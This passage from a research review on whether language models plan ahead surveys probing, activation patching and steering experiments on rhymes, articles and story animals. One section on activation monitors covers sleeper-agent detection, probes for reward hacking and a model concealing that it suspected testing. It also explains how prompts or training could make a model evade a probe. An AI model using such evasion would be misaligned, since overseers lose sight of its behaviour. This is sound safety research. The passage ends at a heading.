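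How far ahead the activations carried information depended heavily on the task. In sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information between the prompt's activations and the model's later states dropped to about a fifth within ten tokens. On the four-node paths, the activations carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to working backwards from the goal, but note that the connections may leave less uncertainty about the last step.

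Xu and colleagues looked for early signs of a model's final answer in its chain of thought. Across twelve tasks, they trained small adapters that transform a hidden state and predict the answer from it. On Parity, the predictions stayed at chance almost to the end. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on these tasks, the adapter gave the answer a probability of 51% when the model had counted all but the last digit, and 97% after it had counted the last one. But on commonsense and general-knowledge questions, the adapters' accuracy rose within the first few tokens.

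To test whether the model decides on such questions before writing its reasoning, Xu and colleagues had the same model answer without any reasoning. On almost every task, these direct answers were right more often than the answers decoded from the early states. If the model had already settled on an answer in those states, the decoded answers should have been right at least as often, so the researchers concluded that the probes had found a rough impression based on pattern matching. The comparison is not quite even, because the adapter may lose some of what the state contains, and a model that answers directly can use all its layers to work on the question. The result is still evidence against the idea that the early states contain a finished answer.

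### Separating content, computation and guidance

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, turns these distinctions into a framework for studying how models represent possible futures. *Content* means that the activations contain information about a possible future. *Computation* means that the model constructs or updates that information, for instance by searching through options. *Guidance* means that the information contributes causally to what the model does. Evidence for one of these does not establish another, and Sion matches the possible claims to four kinds of experiment:

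| Experiment | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative specificity | Changes one possible future and keeps the model's choice, and as much else as possible, the same | The signal tracks that future |
| Reconstruction resistance | Compares the probe with decoders that get only the prompt, the choice or the candidate answers | These simpler decoders do not explain the signal |
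| Prospective computation | Varies how much search the task requires and looks for structured changes inside the model | The data fit a particular kind of computation |
| Causal intervention | Changes the representation of a future and measures the predicted effects | The representation contributes to the output, provided the intervention was selective |

By this standard, the probe results on rhymes and paragraphs are evidence of content, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well they meet the second requirement. Only the fourth kind of experiment provides evidence about whether the model uses that content. Sion carried out the first two kinds, and the results show that even a claim about content is hard to establish.

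In these experiments, Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google, chose between two branches of a small graph described in the prompt. The probe had to identify a state on the branch the model did not choose. Sion originally used the final state on that branch as the target, but an audit found that this state always had the lowest reward printed in the prompt. A decoder could have found it without tracing a path, so Sion switched to an intermediate state. In a preregistered test on 293 matched pairs of graphs, the probe was right on both graphs in 2.0% of pairs. Guessing would give about 2.8%, and a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice reached 19.5%.

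An exploratory probe with better representations of the candidates got 69% of pairs right. But each graph had only two states at that depth, one per branch, so knowing the chosen state is enough to identify the other by elimination. A decoder that did this scored 82%. The probe might therefore have succeeded by detecting only the path the model was about to take.

Sion then designed pairs of graphs that rule out this shortcut. The model's choice, the candidate states and the activations that represent those candidates are identical in both graphs of a pair, but the correct answer differs. A decoder that relies only on what stays the same gives the same answer for both, so it can be right at most half the time. The probe scored 52%, which was not significantly better than chance (p = 0.18).

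The same design would work for paragraph plans. Two documents could have the same title and current paragraph, and differ only in one word of the prompt that sets the subject of the next paragraph. A decoder that always guesses the current paragraph's subject would then be right for at most one document in each pair.

### What a failed probe leaves open

Sion's preregistered probe failed partly because it compared the model's activation with embeddings of the candidate labels taken out of context. In follow-up tests, it could not reliably identify even states printed in the prompt, while simple linear probes could read the model's choice from the activations with at least 97% accuracy. The failure is therefore not evidence that the model lacked a representation of the other branch.

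The remedy is a positive control, a property the probe should find if it works. For the redesigned experiment, Sion required the probe to identify the first state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates with at least 80% accuracy. The probe first reached 40%, so Sion classified that stage's null result as inconclusive. Switching to a different layer raised accuracy to 75%, and adding more training data raised it to 89%. The later score of 52% on the unchosen branch is more informative because the probe had passed this test. That result still applies only to one kind of probe at one position in one model.

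This need not conflict with the finding that activations contain information about unused paths. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained their models on path-finding alone and used activations from the entire prompt, whereas Sion's probe used only those at the last token before the answer.

A probe can fail completely even when the model relies on the probed activation. Suppose two entries of the newline vector, u and v, are each +1 or −1 equally often and independently, and the topic is A when they are equal and B when they differ. A linear probe trained by cross-entropy learns zero weights and gives each topic a probability of 50%, because neither entry alone gives any information about the topic. One of the model's MLPs could easily combine the two. If all later words depended on the result, the probe would still be at chance, but replacing the newline state with one from a text on the other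 topic would change the topic every time.

A nonlinear probe would solve that case, but it would make it harder to rule out that the probe, rather than the model, computes the plan. No probe on the newline would find a plan that the model forms only when it writes the first word of the paragraph.

### When a monitor can do without a causal signal

People who want to monitor a model may object that this standard of evidence is too strict. A barometer helps forecast rain even though moving its needle does not change the weather. Similarly, if a probe reliably predicts that a model is about to produce something harmful, an operator can stop the output without knowing whether the model uses the signal the probe detects.

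Some monitors work on this basis. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe's direction was the average difference between activations on pairs of prompts, such as a question about doing something dangerous followed by "yes" in one prompt and "no" in the other. It detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is exploiting flaws in how its work is scored.

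The early answer signals that Xu and colleagues found are still useful in practice. When they detected a high-confidence signal, they stopped the chain of thought and had the model answer directly. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16% of common-sense questions and never on Parity. Its average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

The objection is sound as long as the monitor is used on the kind of inputs on which someone has measured its accuracy, and its forecasts can be checked against what happens. Forecasts about ordinary paragraphs are easy to check, but the monitor is then less useful, because an operator can often wait a few seconds and read the paragraph itself. Monitoring activations is more useful when the text does not reveal what matters.

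Lindsey (2026) worries about this situation in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now works more on near-term safety. As models do more of their thinking without writing it down, their outputs and written reasoning may reveal fewer problems. In Lindsey's view, this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

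*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so.

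If the model never mentions a belief, there is no later text to compare with the description. The training also doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods. Such checks matter because a decoder this capable could infer much of the explanation itself. Barez and colleagues report that existing tools of this general kind often reconstruct the original prompt from the activation and infer a plausible explanation from that prompt.

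New kinds of input are a problem even for a monitor with a perfect record. Suppose the newline in the toy model copies the first topic the prompt mentions. While people test the monitor, every prompt mentions only one. After release, 20% of users name one topic and then change their mind. The newline still contains the first topic, while any output that depends on the prompt follows the correction. The monitor's accuracy becomes

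1 − 0.2 × (1 − q)

which is 80% if no outputs depend on the newline, 86% if 30% do and 100% if all do. The three monitors had identical scores in testing. An average of 80% may also understate the danger, because someone who wants to evade the monitor can use the second kind of prompt every time.

Training can also break the link between what the probe detects and what the model writes. If developers penalise a model whenever the probe detects a forbidden topic at the newline, and the paragraphs don't depend on the information stored there, the model can learn to stop copying the topic to the newline. This removes the penalty without changing the paragraphs. If the paragraphs do depend on that information, removing it would disrupt them, so training is more likely to change what the model writes. The model might still learn to encode the topic in a form that the probe misses, or to store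 it at another position. The probe would detect the topic less often in all of these cases, so developers would have to check the outputs to find out whether the behaviour had changed.

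## Swapping activations between two runs

Swapping in the newline state from another run could show whether the toy model with two topics used that state, which no probe could show. Researchers have tried this swap, called activation patching, on two plans that probes appear to find in real models: the animal in a short story and the rhyme at the end of a couplet.

### The procedure

Two prompts from Ma and Rui's couplets differ only in the last word of the first line. One begins "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the other "She felt a sudden sense of fear,". Both continue with a line break and the words "and hoped that". Here the run with "fear" is the donor, and the run with "fright" is the recipient of its activation.

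1. Run the model on the donor prompt, with "fear", and save the activation h(l, i) at one layer l and position i.
2. Run the model on the recipient prompt, with "fright", but put the saved activation in place of the model's own at that layer and position.
3. Let the model finish the line. Repeat this with random sampling to get many different lines.
4. Count the lines that rhyme with "fear", and compare the result with the count when nothing is replaced.
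5. Do the same for other layers and positions.

In one such run, the model received the donor's activation at the last word of the first line and wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

A patch at layer l changes only what higher layers can read at that position. Attention heads in lower layers still read the recipient run's own vectors there. An experimenter has to patch every layer at once to replace everything that later positions can read from that position. This is a better test of whether the position matters at all, but patching one layer at a time is better for locating information.

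A patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a donor that begins "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark and recalls its location, while patching from an Italian version of the original prompt shows where it stores the language.

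Prompts for testing planning should therefore differ in little besides the expected outcome. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin explains that if the donor were an entirely different poem, a new rhyme might only mean that the patch had carried over the donor's context. In a minimal pair, the two poems differ in a single rhyme word, so the patch can carry over almost no other difference.

Some experiments add random noise to the key words instead of using a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Restoring MLP activations had a peak effect two to five times higher when they had corrupted the prompt with noise than when they had swapped in a similar name. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that don't occur with ordinary text, and they recommend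 swapping names instead.

The position of the patch matters too, because an activation just before a word mostly serves to produce that word. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a vision-language model, which takes images and text. The researchers showed the model a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as which letter is inside the star. The model wrote its answer straight after a colon. They designed each pair of runs so that each kind of information a patch could carry would produce a different letter.

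Patching the colon in layers up to 20 almost never changed the answer. When layers 23 to 29 were patched, the model named the letter in its own image that was at the location of the donor's answer, so the state at the colon contained a pointer to a location. From layer 30 on, the model repeated the donor's letter in at least 95% of cases. A patch in those last layers would redirect the answer in any language model, whether or not it plans, so experiments on planning have to patch well before the word they are meant to change.

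Distance makes the effect harder to measure. For a single next token, Zhang and Nanda recommend the difference between the logits of the two possible answers. A rhyme comes several words later, and the words in between vary from sample to sample, so experimenters usually count finished lines. The donor's outcome may also be rare even in the donor's own run. If R is the share of lines with the donor's rhyme, a useful measure is

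share transferred = (R with patch − R in recipient) / (R in donor − R in recipient)

which is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if the patched model rhymes with the donor's word as often as the donor run does.

### Controls

A patch could also change the output by disrupting the model's computation. Ma and Rui checked for this with the pair "fright" and "fear", patching the last word of the first line. With the real donor, up to 96% of lines in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B rhymed with "fear". In one control, they replaced the activation with a vector of zeros, which removes the information without adding any. In another, they used a natural activation with no information about "fear", taken from an unrelated sentence about warm weather and singing birds. Almost no lines rhymed with "fear" in either control, so disruption alone does not explain the result. They report these controls for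 the last word but not for the newline, where the question of planning arises.

When an experiment patches a chosen set of attention heads, the natural control is a random set of the same size. Gandikota and colleagues found 16 heads that together redirected the model's answer in 85.9% of cases. Sixteen random heads from the same layers redirected it in at most 0.1%.

Jacopin added two checks of the method. Patching a prompt with its own activations should change nothing, and it changed nothing in all 42 runs. Patching in activations from a donor whose line ends in a different word with the same rhyme should not change the rhyme, and it had no significant effect. Another check, which patches a position where the two prompts have identical activations, revealed a bug in an earlier version of the code.

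### The animal in a short story

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes to predict properties of a whole response from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They chose six properties:

- the length of the response
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- the animal that appears in a story
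- the answer to a multiple-choice question, which the model gives after an explanation
- whether that kind of answer will be correct
- whether the model's verdict on a factual statement will match the truth

The probes, which were small networks with one hidden layer, predicted all six properties better than chance across eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They still did so when trained on one dataset and tested on another. Dong and colleagues call this response planning. By their definition, a model plans if a probe can make non-trivial predictions about its response.

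If a model answers yes-or-no questions in either English or French, a probe could predict "oui" merely by detecting that the response is about to begin in French. To exclude this shortcut, they asked the model for an explanation before the answer, so that the first token would not reveal the answer. A probe could still rely on clues in the prompt. For example, a story that opens in a forest is more likely to feature a fox than a fish.

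Response length can be partly predicted from the prompt alone. In a later study, *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) predicted how many tokens Llama-3.1-8B would use to solve school maths problems. Always guessing the median gave an average error of 58.7 tokens, and a linear probe on the activations reduced this to 42.3. A simple model that used only the prompt's length and vocabulary reduced it to 50.5, half of the probe's improvement.

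Dong and colleagues also applied their probes while the model was writing. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as an early outline, then local writing, then a final phase in which the plan becomes clearer. For the animal, accuracy may have risen late simply because the model was about to write the word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, measured this effect in a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons about several candidate answers. Their probe was at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote its answer in the conclusion, and right 86% of the time one token before. Just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate, another probe of the same kind identified that candidate 97% of the time, while accuracy for the eventual answer was 22%, barely above the chance level of 19%.

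The early signal, at the end of the prompt, is the most relevant to planning. Dong and colleagues left causal experiments on it to future work, and Hanna and Ameisen carried one out in an appendix to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. They kept the stories with the four most common animals and trained a probe to predict the animal from the last token of the prompt.

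For Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also studied, the probe reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first. (F1 combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds. With four equally common animals, random guessing would score about 0.25.) Probes on the Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters came close to 0.6, and probes on the other models stayed below 0.5.

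Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with a random "donor" prompt that had led to a different animal. They replaced the activations at the last token with the donor's in every layer and let the model write its sentence. Because this included the final layer, the first word was always the donor's. If the decoded information determined the animal, the model should also have written about the donor's animal. In every model they patched, fewer than 10% of outputs switched to that animal. Fewer than 30% changed animal at all, although Llama-3-8B responded more than the rest.

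Even the few switches may have nothing to do with the donor's animal. If 30% of outputs changed and were spread evenly across the three other common animals, 10% would match the donor by chance. The test also favored the planning hypothesis because the two prompts came from different stories. The patch could carry over the setting, the characters and the first word along with the animal, and any of these might have helped redirect the sentence.

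Hanna and Ameisen have a separate reason to doubt that the models plan which animal to name. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but "small" and "curious" would suit many other animals, so the model didn't need to choose "fox" before writing them.

### Information in several positions

The best objection to this null result is that the information might be spread out. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that if several features determine the animal, an experimenter would have to change all of them to get a strong effect. Their patch covered every layer at the last token, so it could not have missed anything there. But it did not change the activations at earlier tokens, which later attention heads could still read.

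Suppose three positions in the prompt each add one point to the logit of "fox", and a patch at the last of them moves its point to "dog". "Fox" still leads 2 to 1, so a model that always picks the most likely word still writes "fox", even though the last position contributed a third of the evidence. Measuring the probabilities of "fox" and "dog" at the point where the animal appears would reveal that contribution.

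Gandikota and colleagues measured such a case in a model where 16 heads carry the pointer from earlier words to the colon. When the heads received the donor's information from all earlier tokens, the answer changed as predicted in 87.5% of cases. When they received it from only the word that names the shape, the rate fell to 47.3%. The question mark after that word accounted for only 9.9% on its own, so an experiment restricted to it would have missed most of the effect. No other token accounted for more than 0.2%.

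An experimenter could patch the last ten tokens of the story prompt instead of one, but each additional position brings the recipient closer to an ordinary run on the donor prompt. If the patch includes the words "deep in the forest", the model can infer a suitable animal from them as it writes, so a switch to the donor's animal no longer shows that the model had chosen one in advance. The retest shows that the information at the last token rarely determines the animal by itself, but it does not rule out a plan distributed over the prompt.

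### The rhyme at the end of a couplet

Couplets avoid much of this difficulty because the rhyme depends on one known word and the newline is an obvious place for the model to prepare it. Ma and Rui's newline probes did far better than their probes on ordinary text. They also compared the newline with the first word of the second line to test whether the newline is special. In Gemma-3, the newline probe's advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the advantage was clear only in the largest models. By this measure, large models in all three families seem to prepare the rhyme at the newline.

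Ma and Rui call a position and layer a causally active planning site if patching it substantially redirects the line towards the donor's rhyme. They used five pairs of prompts: doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, grief and pain, fright and fear. They sampled 20 lines for each pair at each layer. The donor and recipient prompts include the same first three words of the second line, so a patch at the newline can't act by changing how the line begins. This avoids the leak through the first token that affects the Continuation ParaScope.

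In Gemma-3-27B, newline patching had its largest effect at layer 33, where 63% of lines took the donor's rhyme. The 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%. In every other model, the effect at the newline was close to zero. Patching all layers at once gave the same result, as these five of the fourteen models illustrate:

| Model | Donor's rhyme after patching the last word | Donor's rhyme after patching the newline |
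|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The column for the last word is a positive control. In Llama-3.1-70B, a patch there redirects three quarters of the lines, which shows that the experiment can detect a change of rhyme. The patch at the newline redirects only 2%, which is therefore good evidence that the model gets its rhyme from elsewhere. In Qwen3-0.6B, neither patch has much effect. The smallest models in that family often fail to rhyme, and we can learn little from a null result at the newline in a model that would not have rhymed anyway.

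The large Qwen3 and Llama-3 models thus behave like the toy model whose newline has no function. A linear probe can decode the rhyme at the newline, but the words that follow depend on "fright" itself.

Jacopin ran a similar test on Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model, to see how far an earlier finding generalises. Researchers at Anthropic had redirected rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku by steering at the newline. When Jacopin patched the newline in every layer of Gemma, 11 of 1,260 lines took the donor's rhyme, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 28% of Gemma's unpatched lines rhymed as the poem required. If the donor poems did equally well, a complete transfer would have redirected about 350 lines, and the 7 extra lines are about 2% of that. The donor's newline vectors differed measurably from the recipient's (their cosine similarity fell as low as 0.925),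 so the newline encoded which word had ended the line, but this difference had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

### The shift near layer 30

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line works very well in early layers but loses most of its effect around layer 30. At about the same depth, patching the newline becomes effective, after having little effect in early layers. Ma and Rui call this crossover a handoff, and it suggests how the model comes to depend on the newline.

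This pattern is what one would expect if attention heads near layer 30 copy the rhyme from the last word to the newline. Patching the last word at layer 10 puts the donor's "fear" in place before the heads read that position, so they copy "fear" to the newline and the second line follows that rhyme. By layer 40, the heads have already copied "fright", so patching the last word no longer matters. At the newline, by contrast, a patch at layer 10 comes too early, because the donor's newline doesn't yet contain the rhyme and the recipient's heads will later write "fright" there. A patch at layer 33 comes after the copying and replaces "fright" with "fear".

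This also explains why patching all layers can redirect 85% of lines when done at the last word and 67% when done at the newline. A patch at the last word changes the newline too, through the same heads, so some lines are counted in both figures.

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the last-word patch shows no such drop, and no layer of the newline takes over from it.

Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering. They averaged activations over 100 prompts for each of ten rhyme sounds and used the differences between the averages as steering vectors. In Gemma-3-27B, adding such a vector at the newline produced the intended rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines across layers 30 to 40. In the other two large models, steering worked only at the last word. Because steering used far more prompts, the agreement makes it less likely that the handoff is peculiar to five prompt pairs. Ma and Rui multiplied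 each vector by 1.5, which pushed the activations further than the natural difference between two rhymes, so the higher percentages don't mean that the newline matters more than patching suggested.

### Five attention heads

Ma and Rui then looked for the heads that do the copying. Replacing the output of one head at a time had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the newline to the last word, and patched the top heads together. Replacing the three heads that put at least 95% of their attention on that word still did almost nothing. When they replaced the top five, 46% of lines took the donor's rhyme.

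The jump makes sense if the heads supply the same information in parallel. When three heads are patched, the other two still write "fright" to the newline. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the extreme version as an AND gate, where a result requires both A and B, so giving the network the donor's value for only one of them has no effect. Testing components one by one would miss the whole group.

Replacing a head's output with its value from the donor run doesn't show that the rhyme came from the last word, because the head's output may also depend on other things that differ in that run. Path patching isolates a single route through the network. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences with the right name, introduced the technique. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set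 of routes.

Ma and Rui did this in two stages. First, they ran the recipient prompt with only the last word's activation replaced by the donor's, and recorded each candidate head's output at the newline. Then they ran the original recipient prompt again, replacing only those heads' outputs at the newline with the recorded values. The last word is intact in this second run, so the donor's rhyme can reach the second line only through these heads.

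With five heads patched, 57% of lines took the donor's rhyme. This is 90% of the 63% rate that Ma and Rui got by replacing the entire newline vector at the best layer, so the five heads seem to deliver nearly all the rhyme information that the newline passes on. Patching random heads, heads chosen because they attend to the comma, or MLPs at the newline had no effect. Adding more heads did not help, and with 15 the rate fell to 32%.

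The result fits a copying mechanism better than it fits the choice of a particular word. The heads attend to "fright" and transfer information from it, but that information could be just the sound that the next line has to match. The model might select "night" only when it reaches the end of the line. Ma and Rui count any line in the donor's rhyme family as a success, so their measure does not distinguish the two explanations.

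A different pair of prompts could test whether the newline contains more than a rhyme sound. Both first lines would end in "fright", but other words would lead the model to end the recipient's couplet with "night" and the donor's with "light". If a patch at the newline made the recipient end in "light", the newline would contain more than the sound. Other information carried over from the donor's context could produce the same result, so the prompts would have to differ as little as possible.

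### Whether Gemma needs its newline

Because the 20 lines from one prompt pair are not independent, Ma and Rui computed their interval by resampling whole pairs. The interval is wide because there are only five pairs, and the effect at layer 33 ranged from 40% in one to 90% in another. For the five heads, the interval on the recovered share extends past 100%. The effect at the newline is far too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain, and another set of rhymes might involve other heads.

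The result is also limited to one model and one task. In rhyming, a single word sets a rigid constraint, and a line break separates that word from the line it constrains. Few other kinds of writing have all these features. The closest comparison for prose is the animal retest, which tested a single sentence.

Within these limits, the newline patch is stronger evidence than copying a state into a blank context. The recipient's prompt still contains "fright", which later heads can attend to, but Gemma-3-27B usually takes its rhyme from the patched newline when the two disagree.

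In an undisturbed run, the newline and "fright" always carry the same rhyme. Patching in the donor's newline is sufficient to change the rhyme, but as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, this does not make the model's own newline necessary for rhyming. Gemma-3-27B might rhyme equally well without it by using "fright" directly. Ma and Rui leave open whether the model uses the newline's rhyme in normal generation or responds to it only when an experimenter inserts it.

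The late drop in the last word's influence suggests that heads in higher layers do not read the rhyme from that word. Heads in lower layers might still do so, since a late patch cannot affect them. An early patch does not show whether they do, because it also changes the activations at the newline.

An experimenter could separate the two routes by replacing the last word's activations with the donor's in every layer while keeping the newline's activations at their original values. If the lines still rhymed with "fright", the rhyme would be coming from the newline alone. If they switched to rhyming with "fear", the direct route would be enough to set the rhyme.

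Gandikota and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their vision-language model. They made the model resolve the donor's pointer at an earlier word, but held the 16 heads that normally carry it to the colon at their original values. The model gave its original answer in 99.8% of cases. When they blocked those heads from attending to the text in an otherwise normal run, the model kept its answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked random heads. Blocking attention from the second line of a couplet to the newline would give similar evidence about Gemma-3-27B, although a model that rhymed despite the block might have switched to a backup route.

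## Whether a plan shapes the words that lead up to it

When Ma and Rui patched the newline in Gemma-3-27B, they counted a line as redirected if its last word had the donor's rhyme, whatever came before it. A model could pass this test by writing the same line and changing only the last word. A poet who has settled on "night" also chooses earlier words that make "night" a natural ending. If a stored rhyme works as a plan in this sense, changing it should change the earlier words as well as the last one.

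### Two conditions for planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* turns this into a definition. Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write a context in which the word fits (backward planning).

Their example of forward planning alone is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the model can predict the word in between, "is", without knowing the capital of Texas. The representation can therefore affect the target word without affecting the word before it. In contrast, "Someone who handles financial records is" continues with "an accountant", and the model has to choose between "a" and "an" based on a noun it hasn't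 written yet.

A good test of backward planning has to check whether the new intermediate words suit the new target, because the words can change without leading up to it. Jacopin's newline steering left the rhyme unchanged but made the intended rhyme word the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples.

### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence for both conditions comes from a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by researchers at Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, which are directions learned by a separately trained network. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line.

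When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This line no longer contained the word "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal. They also suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green" that they had found in a different poem. This intervention changed the prediction for the last word only when they applied it at the newline.

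In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases, which is a measure of forward planning. How well the earlier words in the line led up to the injected word varied from poem to poem. After a first line about moonlight, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where "meadow's" and "verdant" prepare for the last word. In a poem about a bot named Claude, it produced "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing before "green" leads up to it.

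Maar and colleagues object that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so nobody outside the company can reproduce it. Jacopin points out that the study gives no numerical steering strength. The Anthropic researchers themselves found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at. Either their features were incomplete or the model does not always plan.

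### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested both conditions on hundreds of prompts, in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their features come from transcoders. A transcoder is a wide network that learns to imitate one of the model's MLPs. From the MLP's input h, it computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

MLP output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is one feature. The transcoders for Qwen3 have 163,840 features per layer. They are trained to keep most features at zero on any given input, which makes the active ones easier to interpret. To intervene, the experimenter changes z to z' and adds W_dec (z' − z) to the output of the real MLP. The rest of the model then runs as usual.

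The main task uses descriptions of 458 professions and objects, of which 353 require "a" and 105 require "an". All five models were right in more than 80% of the "a" cases. The two smallest always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model was right in more than 80% of the "an" cases.

The small models fail even though they can work out the answer. In a similar task, the prompt says that there were 5 dogs but 4 left, and the model has to continue "Now there". Small models would write "are 1 dog", which shows that they can compute the number but don't use it to choose the verb.

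Hanna and Ameisen then looked for planning features, which they defined as features active at the last word of the prompt that either raised the logit of the planned noun or responded mainly to texts containing that noun. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. When "an" was correct, zeroing made it less likely and boosting made it much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that often got it wrong. When "a" was correct, neither intervention had much effect. This makes sense if "a" is the default and the model uses the noun only to override it.

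They also checked several other explanations:

- **Any strong intervention might have the same effect.** They repeated the experiment with equally many random features that were active at the same position. Boosting these did not help, although zeroing them occasionally did some harm.
- **The "accountant" feature might raise the logit of "an" directly.** They changed the planning features while holding all other features at their original values, which leaves only the direct effect. Zeroing then did less harm, and boosting hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "an".
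- **The model might treat "an accountant" as one long word.** Hanna and Ameisen answer that they found similar planning features in the task with the dogs, where it is much less plausible that "is 1 dog" is a single unit.

This is good evidence for backward planning over a distance of one word, but the mechanism does not seem to be general. In a Spanish version, where the choice is between "el" and "la", the models had few planning features and the interventions did very little. Results were better in Chinese, where nouns require particular measure words, much as English has "a loaf of bread". Swapping the planning features between ten example sentences produced the expected measure word in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest.

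Hanna and Ameisen also boosted the "a/an" planning features while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but rarely put an article before it. This supports their claim that the features do not promote the article directly. It also suggests that a model can represent a future word without producing a suitable context for it. They suspect that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the common cases that matter most for predicting text.

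### Rhymes in Qwen3

A couplet requires a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and had the Qwen3 models complete them. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, the models had features for the sounds of the rhyme, such as one for the vowel in "stayed" and another for its final "d".

To change the rhyme, they multiplied these features by −3 and added the rhyme features from another couplet at seven times their original strength. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, about 40% of the lines then took the new rhyme. These models often fail to rhyme even without interference, so a rate of 40% is clear evidence of forward planning.

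Steering also changed the wording before the rhyme. In the same two models, steered lines diverged from the original earlier than lines resampled without steering. To test whether the new wording prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and steered lines and had the model fill it in, both with and without steering.

| Wording before the last word | Steering | Result |
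|---|---|---|
| Original | On | New rhyme at a moderate rate |
| From the steered run | On | New rhyme at about the same rate |
| Original | Off | Original rhyme in nearly 100% of cases |
| From the steered run | Off | Original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases |

The model produced the new rhyme no more often after the steered wording than after the original wording, although the results for the larger models leaned slightly towards the steered wording. This suggests that the steered wording had not prepared for the new rhyme. The drop from 100% to 60% could mean that the original wording favoured the original rhyme, but the 100% is inflated because Hanna and Ameisen used only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully.

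The circuit they traced helps explain this result. For most of the second line, the rhyme information stays at the end of the first line and the model makes little use of it. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line end become active. These features make attention heads attend to the end of the first line, where "end of line" features mark the position, and the heads bring the rhyme information forward. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the features for an approaching line end early in the line, the models rhymed more than two words early, and sometimes more than once, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

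They also set the "end of line" features at the end of the first line to −5 times their normal values. In every model larger than 0.6 billion parameters, this cut the share of rhyming lines to below 20% on couplets that the model had previously rhymed every time. When they read the outputs, they saw no loss of fluency, even though most lines no longer rhymed. They did not measure fluency, so a small decline in quality is possible.

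The models showed signs of planning over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, the largest model had a feature for a specific word, such as "night", that was active before the phrase "in the night" was complete. Hanna and Ameisen boosted features of this kind while the models continued fragments of children's stories. In one story, this changed "saw a cat and started to follow it" to "saw a cat in the night", where "in the" leads up to the new word. Even in the best model, only 10% of outputs contained the word, were coherent and had adapted the context to it.

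### Steering with average differences

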